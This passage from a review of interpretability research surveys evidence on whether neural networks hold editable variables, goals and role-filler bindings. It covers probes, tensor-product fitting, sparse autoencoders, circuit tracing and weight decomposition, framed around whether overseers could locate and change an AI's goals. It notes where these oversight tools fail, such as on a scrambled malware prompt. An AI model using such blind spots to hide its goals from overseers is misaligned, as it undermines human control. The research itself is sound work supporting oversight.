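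The fully trained network still used the first-line shortcut. When the answer was on line 1, it usually sent the number straight to the output position in an early layer, and it relied on the general mechanism mainly when the shortcut would fail. An edit to the general mechanism could therefore work on most programs but have little effect on those where the network uses the shortcut. A test set with few such programs would hardly reveal the problem.

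### A small agent without a goal to rewrite

All these tasks have variables that a programmer would write down. A goal is a harder case, and retargeting an AI's search depends on it. *Searching for Goals*, an undated blog post, describes an attempt to retarget a small agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional Minecraft-like game in which players gather resources, fight monsters and make tools.

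The researchers first trained probes to read the agent's current goal from its activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only what the agent could see. For example, an agent standing next to a tree with an empty inventory will probably collect wood, which can be predicted without its activations. Pushing the activations along the directions the probes found didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

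Changing the weights worked better. The researchers retrained copies of the agent with new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, then copied the weights that had changed most back into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task. The post concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to goals, which people can at least partly retarget, but no long-range reasoning that they could direct toward a new goal.

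The weights for each goal also came from training on that goal, so retargeting the agent did not mean putting a new value into an existing slot. Li and Webb's results suggest that the agent might lack a slot because its overall reward stayed the same throughout its original training, so a variable for the overall goal would have held only one value. This is a conjecture, since the agent did have to switch between many smaller tasks. The probes were also linear and could have missed a goal stored in another form. Small agents can plan, and the post cites work on one in a different game that searches ahead internally, although that game has only one goal. The researchers think that agents built on language models may be easier to retarget because they have already learned about so many possible goals, but their experiment doesn't test this.

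### Why large models need their own evidence

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce variables that a network uses and people can change, even in networks with no special machinery for symbols. They also give some idea of when this happens, but applying that to a large language model is difficult because some features of its training data favour such variables and others work against them. Its vocabulary of many thousands of tokens favours the symbolic solution in Li and Webb's task. But many English words have nearly fixed roles. "Alice" is almost always a name and "friendly" almost always an attribute, and nearly fixed roles lowered the flip rate in the binding task even with 20,000 words. A large model's training set is too big for anyone to determine the net effect by inspecting it, and for a variable such as a goal, it isn't even clear what would count as a large vocabulary.

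Size may not help either. In Li and Webb's comparison on 50 words, only the larger network started with a statistical solution. Large models also learn many tasks at once, and Nanda and colleagues warned that they use more and larger mechanisms than a network that only adds. Even networks that perform closely matched tasks may use different mechanisms. Li and Webb reproduced the first step that Yang and colleagues had found in pretrained models but not the later steps, which they suspect need a greater variety of rules. The small network applied a pattern by rotation, but someone who expected a large model to do the same would be looking for the wrong mechanism.

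There is some reason to expect findings to transfer between models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes criteria for which mechanisms should recur across models, and finds training milestones that are highly correlated across them. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026) looks for small subspaces shared by independently trained networks, because what appears in a single network may be an accident of its training run. In its modular addition networks, a compact shared mechanism formed during grokking and then spread over many redundant copies as training continued. So further training can make an existing mechanism harder to identify, although it produced a clean variable in Li and Webb's networks. Researchers can train five or a hundred copies of a small network to find out which happens. The largest models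 are far too expensive for that, so researchers have to test their structure in the one copy that exists.

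## Interventions on pretrained language models

Anyone with a copy of a large language model's weights can change its activations as it runs. Several groups have used such edits to test whether models represent their input with particular variables, or with particular roles and fillers. The method requires published weights, so the results come from models that are noticeably less capable than the strongest ones.

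### From words to variables and back

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on the ABA and ABB patterns that Li and Webb later taught to small networks. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first two tokens of a third, which the model had to complete. The prompts used random tokens, but a version in ordinary words would be "cup tree cup, lamp door lamp, fox key", where the answer is "fox". The model completed 95% of the random-token prompts correctly.

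They proposed that different attention heads carry out three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the pattern over these marks and predict that the next word will be an A.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that is A in the unfinished example and output it.

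To test the first two stages, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same answer. The prompt above is paired with "tree cup cup, door lamp lamp, key fox", which follows the pattern ABB, so its answer is also "fox". Suppose we run the first prompt but copy in some activity from the second. If that activity stores the word "fox", the answer won't change. If it stores the rule that the last word repeats the second, the model should apply this rule to "fox key" and answer "key". Copying pushed the model towards "key" when the activity came from early layers at the last word of each example, or from middle layers at the end of the prompt.

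For the retrieval heads, both prompts followed the same pattern, but one ended in "fox key" and the other in "key fox". Copying activity from one prompt to the other should change the answer only if that activity stores the word itself. This effect appeared in late layers at the end of the prompt. The heads also seem to be necessary. Removing the most influential heads of any one kind quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero, while removing the least influential heads from the same layers did so only when almost all of the model's heads were gone. However, the copying experiments measured how far the model's preference shifted from one answer to the other, which is a weaker test than measuring the share of answers that changed.

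The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the heads in the first two stages kept some trace of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. In a later version of the paper, they extended the study to 13 models from four families and added analogies between strings of letters and between words. They found robust evidence for the three stages in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, but the results for GPT-2 were less clear. GPT-2's design is probably not the obstacle, since Li and Webb's networks shared it and developed a variable for the role.

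*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* (Wessel) traced the same stages in three model families while varying the number of examples in the prompt. With no examples, the prompt doesn't show which pattern to continue, and accuracy was 1%. Copying in activity from runs with more examples raised it to 56%. With one example, copying raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Copying activity from the middle stage also worked when the two prompts shared no words, as expected if that stage handles variables rather than words.

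### Fitting tensor products to activations

Yang and colleagues looked for one variable with two values. McCoy and colleagues tested the more ambitious guess that a model's activations for a whole sentence, sum or program form a tensor product representation. Their method, DISCOVER, has four steps:

1. Decide which fillers and roles each input contains.
2. Build a simple model with one vector for every filler and one for every role. It multiplies each filler by its role, adds the results, and applies a single linear transformation to the total.
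3. Adjust the vectors and the transformation until the output is as close as possible to the network's own activations.
4. On new inputs, put the fitted activations in place of the real ones, let the network finish, and count how often it gives the right answer.

The linear transformation accommodates networks that store the right structure in stretched or rotated form. Unlike distributed alignment search, step 3 uses only the network's activations, not its answers.

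Step 1 is where people contribute most, because the same input can have many sets of roles. For the list Q M Z C, McCoy and colleagues compared five:

| Role scheme | Role of M |
|---|---|
| Left to right | Second |
| Right to left | Third from last |
| Bidirectional | Second and third from last |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z |
| Bag of words | Present |

They first tried these on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. With bidirectional roles, the fitted activations gave an average accuracy of at least 97.3% for every combination of task and network design. The neighbour scheme did worse every time, although it has 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme has only 21, so a good fit doesn't come just from having more numbers to tune. The bag of words, which ignores order, failed on all three tasks but did reasonably well on networks trained to sort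 letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

A good fit shows that the guessed structure contains everything the network needs, but parts of that structure may be absent from the network. For example, a bidirectional scheme would also perfectly fit a network that stores only left-to-right positions.

### Seven models and six tasks

Since most language models can't look ahead, the full stop is the first place where a model could store a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues analysed full stops in seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They trained a separate decoder network to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's activations alone.

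For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no errors, whether it received a model's own activations or the fitted ones. Bidirectional roles also gave a close fit for lists of nouns and for sentences with more complicated grammar. Grammatical roles did worse than word order on the complicated sentences, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis. The activations at full stops therefore seem to store mainly word order.

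Because the decoder gave the answers, this part of the study shows that all seven models contain the structure but not that they use it. To test whether a model uses it, McCoy and colleagues had one model, GPT-OSS, complete six kinds of task itself. The table gives a simplified example of each.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
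| Code execution | A function that puts Q at the front of a list, applied to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive voice | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The economists stopped the tourists. | The economists stop the tourists. |
| Questions | The painter will visit the runner. | Will the painter visit the runner? |

They replaced the activations in all 25 layers for the whole input, except the instructions and worked examples that were the same in every prompt. On every task, the best scheme used roles specific to that task, such as "subject noun" or "second letter of list x". Under this scheme, the activations for each token also represent every earlier token. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the activations for "poet" would include "spy" in the role "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun".

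With this scheme, GPT-OSS did almost as well on the fitted activations as on its own activations. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each token stored only itself did worse, so the model combines several items in one place. But on the three grammar tasks, schemes based on word order did almost as well as those based on grammatical roles, so the fit alone is weak evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammar there.

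### Moving an adjective

A tensor product representation is a sum, so people can edit it by subtracting one term and adding another. Suppose GPT-OSS is asked to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense, and the aim is to make it answer "The polite economists stop the tourists" without changing the prompt.

Let the vector for "polite" be (1, 2), the role of subject adjective (1, 0), and the role of object adjective (0, 1). "Polite" is then a grid with rows (0, 1) and (0, 2) as an object adjective, and a grid with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) as a subject adjective. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject means subtracting the first grid and adding the second, which changes the total by (1, −1) in the top row and (2, −2) in the bottom row, whatever else is in the sentence.

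In GPT-OSS, the linear transformation spreads such a change across all 2,880 numbers in a token's activations. McCoy and colleagues also have to edit many tokens, making a change at every token and layer where the scheme predicts a difference. At the object noun, "tourists", for example, they have to remove the record of "polite" as the object's adjective and add a record of it as the subject's adjective.

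In 98.0% of attempts, GPT-OSS then behaved as if the adjective had been in its new position. Moving a relative clause, such as "who advised the doctor", worked 95.8% of the time, even though this could require changing a verb in the answer from singular to plural. Moving a prepositional phrase worked 89.2% of the time. Other edits changed a filler but kept its role. For example, turning the 3 into an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits succeeded 97.8% of the time. Across all 31 kinds of edit, with 100 attempts at each, the mean success rate was 90.3%.

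Editing only the token in question worked nearly as well for changing a filler, but much worse for changing a role. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at that word, while its place in the structure is spread over the words that follow. An overseer who edited a single location could change what a sentence is about more easily than who does what to whom.

An edit might succeed by changing a word's position in the sequence rather than its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". Moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from fifth place to eighth in both sentences, but the grammatical change is different. If only position mattered, the edit for one sentence would also work on the other. Each edit succeeded on its own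 sentence 94–100% of the time. The other sentence's edit almost always failed for prepositional phrases, but succeeded up to 61% of the time for some relative clauses. The edits therefore depend mainly on grammar and partly on word order.

### Pairs the fit had never seen

None of this proves that a model binds fillers to roles systematically. A fit with enough dimensions can learn unrelated vectors for "polite as subject adjective" and "polite as object adjective", which would be the kind of features that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. McCoy and colleagues showed this problem with an artificial encoder that assigned a random vector to each pair of role and filler. DISCOVER fitted the encoder well on familiar pairs but failed completely on new ones.

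They therefore repeated the fitting with some pairs withheld. For example, the fitting data might include many lists of letters but none with C in third place. If the model has a consistent way of binding, the vector for C and the vector for third place should be enough to predict the missing pair.

They compared the results with a demanding baseline, the best accuracy the decoder could reach without systematic binding. Suppose a list has three letters in positions where they never appeared in the data used for the fit, and everything else in the list is clear. Without systematic binding, the decoder would have to place those three letters at random in the three empty positions, which gives the right order one time in six. With two such letters, it would be right half the time.

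Results at the full stops were well above this baseline in all seven models, except at the first layer in some cases. GPT-OSS beat the baseline on five of the six tasks. On the examples McCoy and colleagues used to tune the method, with two withheld pairs, accuracy was 94% for syllogisms, about 100% for code and the three grammar tasks, and 43% for arithmetic, which was below the 50% baseline.

These scores depend on a penalty that discourages the fit from using more dimensions than it needs. Without the penalty, the arithmetic score fell to 8%, and the sentence scores for three of the other models fell from 86–90% to zero. The successes still stand, because McCoy and colleagues measured them on pairs they hadn't used for tuning, and a penalty can't create a regularity that isn't there. But the dependence on the penalty makes the failure in arithmetic harder to interpret. GPT-OSS may not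 bind numbers to positions systematically, or the fit may have had too little to learn from, since there are only ten digits and each position was missing three of them.

The withheld pairs were left out of the fit, but GPT-OSS's training data presumably included such combinations. McCoy and colleagues point out that a network's representations might be systematic only for combinations that appeared in its training data. They give the example of word2vec, an older system that stores one vector per word. Subtracting its vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding its vector for "woman" gives a result close to its vector for "queen". But if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, word2vec would have had no useful vector for it. A similar limitation could explain why networks with compositional representations still do badly on tests like COGS.

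### A cleaner copy than the original

The decoder for GPT-OSS's middle layer reconstructed 71% of complicated sentences exactly from the real activations at their full stops, but 96% from the fitted activations. This looks paradoxical because the decoder had trained only on real activations.

McCoy and colleagues explain this by supposing that the real activations follow a tensor product structure imperfectly. The decoder learns to rely on the structure because it is the most useful regularity available, but deviations from it cause mistakes. The fitted activations have the same structure without the deviations, so the decoder would make fewer mistakes with them.

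This is their most direct evidence for limitivism, the view that networks are only approximately symbolic. They argue that eliminativism can't explain why edits to the supposed symbols change the output as predicted, while strict implementationalism can't explain why the edits sometimes fail or why a cleaned-up copy works better. The deviations may be noise, or they may be useful, for example by letting a model combine grammar with the many loose statistical regularities of language.

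The argument has a gap, because an imperfect result can come from the tool as well as from the network. McCoy and colleagues assumed that the same roles apply in every layer of GPT-OSS, which they acknowledge may be wrong. A better choice of roles might raise the success rate above 0.903. The 96% figure must also be interpreted carefully, because DISCOVER builds the clean activations from the sentence itself and so can restore details that the model's own activations have lost. The comparison shows which structure the decoder relies on, but it doesn't provide a way to read a blurred sentence without already knowing it.

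Other limits apply to the whole study. People supplied the roles, and for GPT-OSS they wrote a different parsing procedure for each task, with as many as 3,771 roles for code execution. A short conventional program could do any of the tasks perfectly, and the prompts followed fixed templates. Nobody has an equally clear set of roles for an open-ended conversation, let alone for an AI system's plans. The study also doesn't explain how a transformer produces these activations without a component that computes a tensor product. Other mathematical schemes for binding are special cases of the one McCoy and colleagues fitted, so a good fit doesn't show which scheme a model uses.

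### How models find what goes with what

Other researchers have studied binding by tracing how a model retrieves an answer. After reading "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a model can answer "Who loves pie?", so it must have connected each person with the right food. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model does this with *binding IDs*, adding one vector to its activations for "Pete" and "jam" and a different one to those for "Ann" and "pie", so that each person shares a vector with the right food.

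Binding IDs use addition instead of the multiplication used in tensor products. Addition can work here because a transformer keeps separate activations for each token, so "Pete" and "Ann" don't have to share a single list of numbers. At the full stop of a sentence, information about both names does have to share one list.

Later studies concluded that models retrieve the answer by position. On this account, the model works out that "pie" is in the second clause and then fetches the person from the second clause. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this holds only for short lists. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and identified three mechanisms, which they separated with an interchange intervention on a pair of prompts:

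- The original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- The other prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the activity at the end of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. If the copied activity encodes "look in the second clause" (the positional mechanism), the answer to the first prompt becomes "jam". If it encodes "look for Ann" (the lexical mechanism), the answer becomes "ale". If it points directly at the word "pie" (the reflexive mechanism), the answer becomes "pie".

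The reflexive mechanism is useful because a transformer's activations at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activations for "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so the model can't work out who loves tea by matching "tea" against them. To check that the copied activity was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied activity from a second prompt whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the original. The model did not answer "cod", which is expected of a pointer whose target is missing. When they copied activity from one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod".

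With 20 clauses, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the remaining answers came from nearby clauses, so the model's record of position is imprecise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula that combines this imprecise position signal with precise lexical and reflexive signals. For one model, the formula's predicted answer probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the actual ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 from treating all the answers as equally likely.

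The pattern also held at first when filler sentences were added between the clauses, but as the prompt grew towards 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the record of position almost vanished for most of the first half of the list. This may explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents. The result is also a warning about interventions, because someone who tested an edit to the positional variable on two or three clauses would have seen it work and had little reason to expect it to fail on twenty.

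In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied similar methods to stories in which two characters change the state of different objects, sometimes without seeing each other do it, and the model has to say what one character believes. They found that the model links each character, object and state through markers of the order in which they appeared, then looks back to retrieve the state needed to answer the question. When the story mentions that one character can see the other, the model uses a further marker to update its representation of what the observer believes.

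Of these results, this one comes closest to the thought logging that Chalmers proposed, because it concerns who believes what. But the beliefs belong to characters in a story, and the model might store its own beliefs differently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the study also used very short contexts, where they found position to be reliable.

### Arithmetic and state tracking

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that several language models do simple sums with a collection of heuristics instead of a symbolic algorithm like the one taught in school. Individual units respond to patterns in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit. For 37 + 45, one unit might favour answers between 80 and 90 while another favours answers that end in 2, which together single out 82. Nikankin and colleagues attribute most of the models' accuracy to the combined effect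 of such units, with no fixed order of steps.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in three mid-sized models. These models represent a number by its positions on several circles of different sizes and along a line, which together form a helix. They appear to add by combining the positions of the two numbers, much like the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network. Interventions on the helix changed the answers, so the models use it.

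The two accounts may be compatible, since units that respond to ranges and last digits could be detecting positions on a line and a circle. Both are evidence against the idea that a language model adds by carrying digits from one column to the next. An overseer could still locate and change the number 37 in a helix, so the number is a recoverable variable. The step that adds 37 and 45 is harder to recover if it consists of many partial rules, because correcting one rule would fix some sums and leave others wrong. If many of these rules apply only to a particular number in a particular position, they could also help explain why DISCOVER failed on unfamiliar pairs in arithmetic, but no experiment has tested this.

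Tracking a changing situation is another task with an obvious symbolic solution. Someone watching a magician swap cups in a row can remember the current order and update it after every swap. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied language models they had trained or fine-tuned on this kind of problem, and found two mechanisms that differ from this step-by-step updating. In one, the model merges consecutive swaps into larger rearrangements, then merges those, until a single rearrangement remains. Eight swaps take three rounds instead of eight steps, which suits a transformer because it has a limited number of layers.

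The other mechanism begins by checking whether the number of swaps is odd or even. An odd number of swaps can never produce the same order as an even number, so this check rules out half the possible orders, leaving 60 of 120 for five cups. The model then narrows these down by merging swaps as before. Models that relied on this shortcut tended to generalise less well, and the choice of earlier training tasks could steer a model towards either mechanism.

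Merging swaps is a valid algorithm, and a causal abstraction could describe it. But the model doesn't need to store the order of the cups after each swap, just as the small transformers count without storing a count.

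## Searching for structure without knowing it in advance

Distributed alignment search and DISCOVER can test only an algorithm or a set of roles that people have already written down. Overseers who worry about a hidden goal may not know which goal to look for, or whether people have a word for it. Even after testing and rejecting ten guesses, they would know little about the goals they hadn't tested. Several methods therefore use a program to generate candidate structures, which people then interpret.

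### Learning the roles

In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), Soulos, McCoy and colleagues used a program called ROLE to find the roles for a small recurrent network. ROLE starts with 50 blank roles and learns to assign one to each word of the input so that the resulting tensor product representation is as close as possible to the network's activations.

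The network had learned to carry out SCAN commands, with 98.47% accuracy on new ones. It compressed each command into 100 numbers. When ROLE's approximation replaced those numbers, the network still produced the right actions 94.83% of the time. The best hand-designed scheme, based on neighbouring words, reached 44.00%, and one based on left-to-right word order reached 6.68%.

ROLE numbers its roles instead of naming them, but Soulos and colleagues worked out what they meant. Only the word "and" gets role 30, and role 17 appears only in commands that contain "after". In "jump left after walk twice", "left" gets role 8 because it ends the part before "after", and "twice" gets role 46 because it ends the part that follows. The researchers' rules for assigning roles predicted every role correctly in 98.7% of test commands. Edits based on these roles also worked. For example, replacing "opposite"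 with "around" in the activations for "jump opposite left" produced the actions for "jump around left".

Unlike ordinary language, SCAN follows exact rules. When Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to four networks that encode English sentences, they found no evidence of compositional structure. Those networks are now very old, and the study didn't cover transformers. ROLE is also given the fillers, which are the words of the input. A goal that a network acquired in training needn't correspond to any of those words.

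### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to specify even the fillers in advance. They address the problem that a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that overlaps a little with the others. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

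A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The encoder multiplies the activations by a set of weights, adds an offset, and sets any negative result to zero, which gives one number for each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by that entry's number and adds up the results to reconstruct the activations. Training adjusts both parts to reduce a loss:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

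A common penalty is the sum of the entries' numbers, weighted by λ. Some newer versions instead keep a fixed count of the largest numbers and set the rest to zero. Neither approach requires anyone to supply a list of concepts.

Suppose a network represents blue as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), so that a blue square is (1, 1). Let λ be 0.1, and let every dictionary entry have length 1. These are three ways to describe the blue square:

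| Active entries | Reconstruction | Squared error | λ × penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Blue, square | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One entry for "blue square" | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The loss is lowest when one entry merges two concepts that the network represents separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) discusses a larger version of this example, with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary may have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary may have nine, one for each combination, because then only one entry has to be active at a time. The sparsity penalty can therefore hide the kind of structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about.

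### A list of features has no roles

The binding problem also arises here. A dictionary with entries for *assistant*, *user* and *deceive* gives the same list for "The assistant deceived the user" and "The user deceived the assistant", although an overseer would react very differently to the two sentences.

If the network's activations distinguish the two sentences, the difference may appear in the sizes of the entries' numbers, in the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, or in more specific entries such as *assistant as deceiver*. These specific entries are like the unrelated features that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. A tensor product representation with 1,000 nouns and 10 roles uses 1,010 vectors, whereas a dictionary may need 10,000 entries to cover the same pairs, and finding one of these entries doesn't help people find the others. The network may bind fillers to roles systematically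 even if the dictionary has a separate, unrelated entry for each pair.

### From features to circuits

A list of features also doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed *circuit tracing* to try to show these connections (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). A transformer layer usually contains a multilayer perceptron as well as attention heads. The researchers trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and uses a few active features to predict the perceptrons' outputs. They then replaced the perceptrons with the transcoder to get a *replacement model* made largely of features.

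To study a particular prompt, they add back the transcoder's errors as *error nodes* and hold the attention patterns fixed. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features. An *attribution graph* shows every contribution to these sums as an arrow, tracing paths from the prompt to the answer. Such graphs can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes that matter least. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. People then group features with related meanings by hand.

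*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contained a path from *Dallas* to *Texas* to *Austin*, as well as a shortcut directly from *Dallas* to *Austin*. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

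Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model had planned a rhyme. Asked to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and changing them changed how the line ended. An overseer would want discoveries like this, because the plan was nowhere in the text and the researchers had expected improvisation. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the others or the transcoder had missed the plan.

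### How much the graphs explained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, their findings cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues report more formal measures of how closely their replacement model matches the original. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features. When it replaced the perceptrons, the model's top choice of next token matched the original's 50% of the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had 30 million features. Editing a feature had reasonably similar effects on the next layer in the replacement and original models, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

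The method treats attention patterns as fixed, so the graphs don't explain why a model attends to one token rather than another. This omission matters at least as much as these percentages. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made the graphs "essentially useless". The gap is serious for anyone interested in symbols, since studies of binding suggest that models find the right filler for a role largely through which tokens they attend to.

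Unusual inputs can also be hard to analyze. When a prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. A transcoder is trained on typical text, so it is likely to do worst on the strange inputs that overseers most need to understand.

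Someone also has to describe each feature in words. Language models can draft the descriptions, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human ones more reliable. Human descriptions can still be wrong. When the team checked features for two-digit addition against all 10,000 possible sums, it found that the labels it had based on ordinary text were often mistaken. For example, it had labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when the feature actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can run such a complete check on a feature that seems to represent reluctance or deceit.

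Other researchers can draw these graphs for themselves, because Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released a library that works on popular open-weight models.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

If a sparse autoencoder finds the features that a network uses, repeating the training should produce the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 entries and saw the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. They paired up the entries to make the two dictionaries match as well as possible. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder weights each had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its partner's, where 1 means the same direction.

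Only 42% of the entries were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, 30% were shared. Training more dictionaries increased the share of entries with a match only slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the entries in a typical one still had no match in any of the others.

Many of the unmatched entries had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, although shared entries were easier to describe on average. A single training run therefore misses some features that people could have understood.

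The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Earlier work found over 90% agreement on GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the older type is more stable. Longer training also increased agreement. Larger dictionaries reduced it, which is a drawback because people use them to capture more of what a network represents.

To study the effect of dictionary size, Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. They then moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because they repeated information that was already there. They also tested two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

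Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary entries of the first, to see whether the entries had parts. An entry for Einstein broke down into *scientist*, *Germany* and *famous person*, among others. So small dictionaries are incomplete, and the entries of large ones are often not basic units. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

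Large transcoders have a similar problem with concepts that are too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Someone who wanted to find or suppress everything that makes the model write "during" would need a collection of features and wouldn't know whether it was complete.

### Features that aren't single directions

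Each dictionary entry is a single direction, but some variables need more than one. The small networks that did modular addition placed numbers around circles, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found circles for days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles to calculate, for instance, which day comes a given number of days after another.

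A circle needs two dimensions, and neither means much without the other. A sparse autoencoder can cover it with several entries, each active on part of the circle, just as a few straight lines can approximate a curve. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this may be one reason runs disagree, because there are many ways to divide a curve. An overseer who read the entries one at a time would see several features and could miss that they make up a single variable.

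The circle may not be the final description either. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examined how Llama-3.1-8B represents weekdays, using 6,720 sentences that mention two days with different degrees of confidence, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Such sentences are a good test of the shape because, if the model could only represent points on a ring, moving gradually from Monday to Wednesday would take it through Tuesday, even if the sentence never mentioned Tuesday.

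### Taking the weights apart

All of these methods describe activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead divides up the weights, which determine how the network computes its activations. It splits each table of weights into simple pieces that add up to the original table, apart from a small remainder. Each piece measures the activations along one direction and writes the result along another.

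There are infinitely many ways to split a table like this. The method searches for a split in which the network needs only a few pieces on any given input, and removing any combination of the others leaves its output almost unchanged. During training, the method samples some of these combinations at random and searches for others whose removal changes the output as much as possible.

Without the words "any combination", the method could create a separate piece for every training example, each giving the right output on its own example. The result would be a lookup table that showed nothing about how the network works. Such pieces fail the test because they would interfere badly with one another whenever several were switched on at once.

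Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The network used about 10,000 pieces and needed, on average, 205 of them for each token. Many had recognisable functions, such as responding to the word "it" or to forms of the verb "to be". Most of the pieces in the attention layers were spread over several heads, so inspecting one head at a time would have revealed only part of each.

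The method largely avoids feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, that number grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

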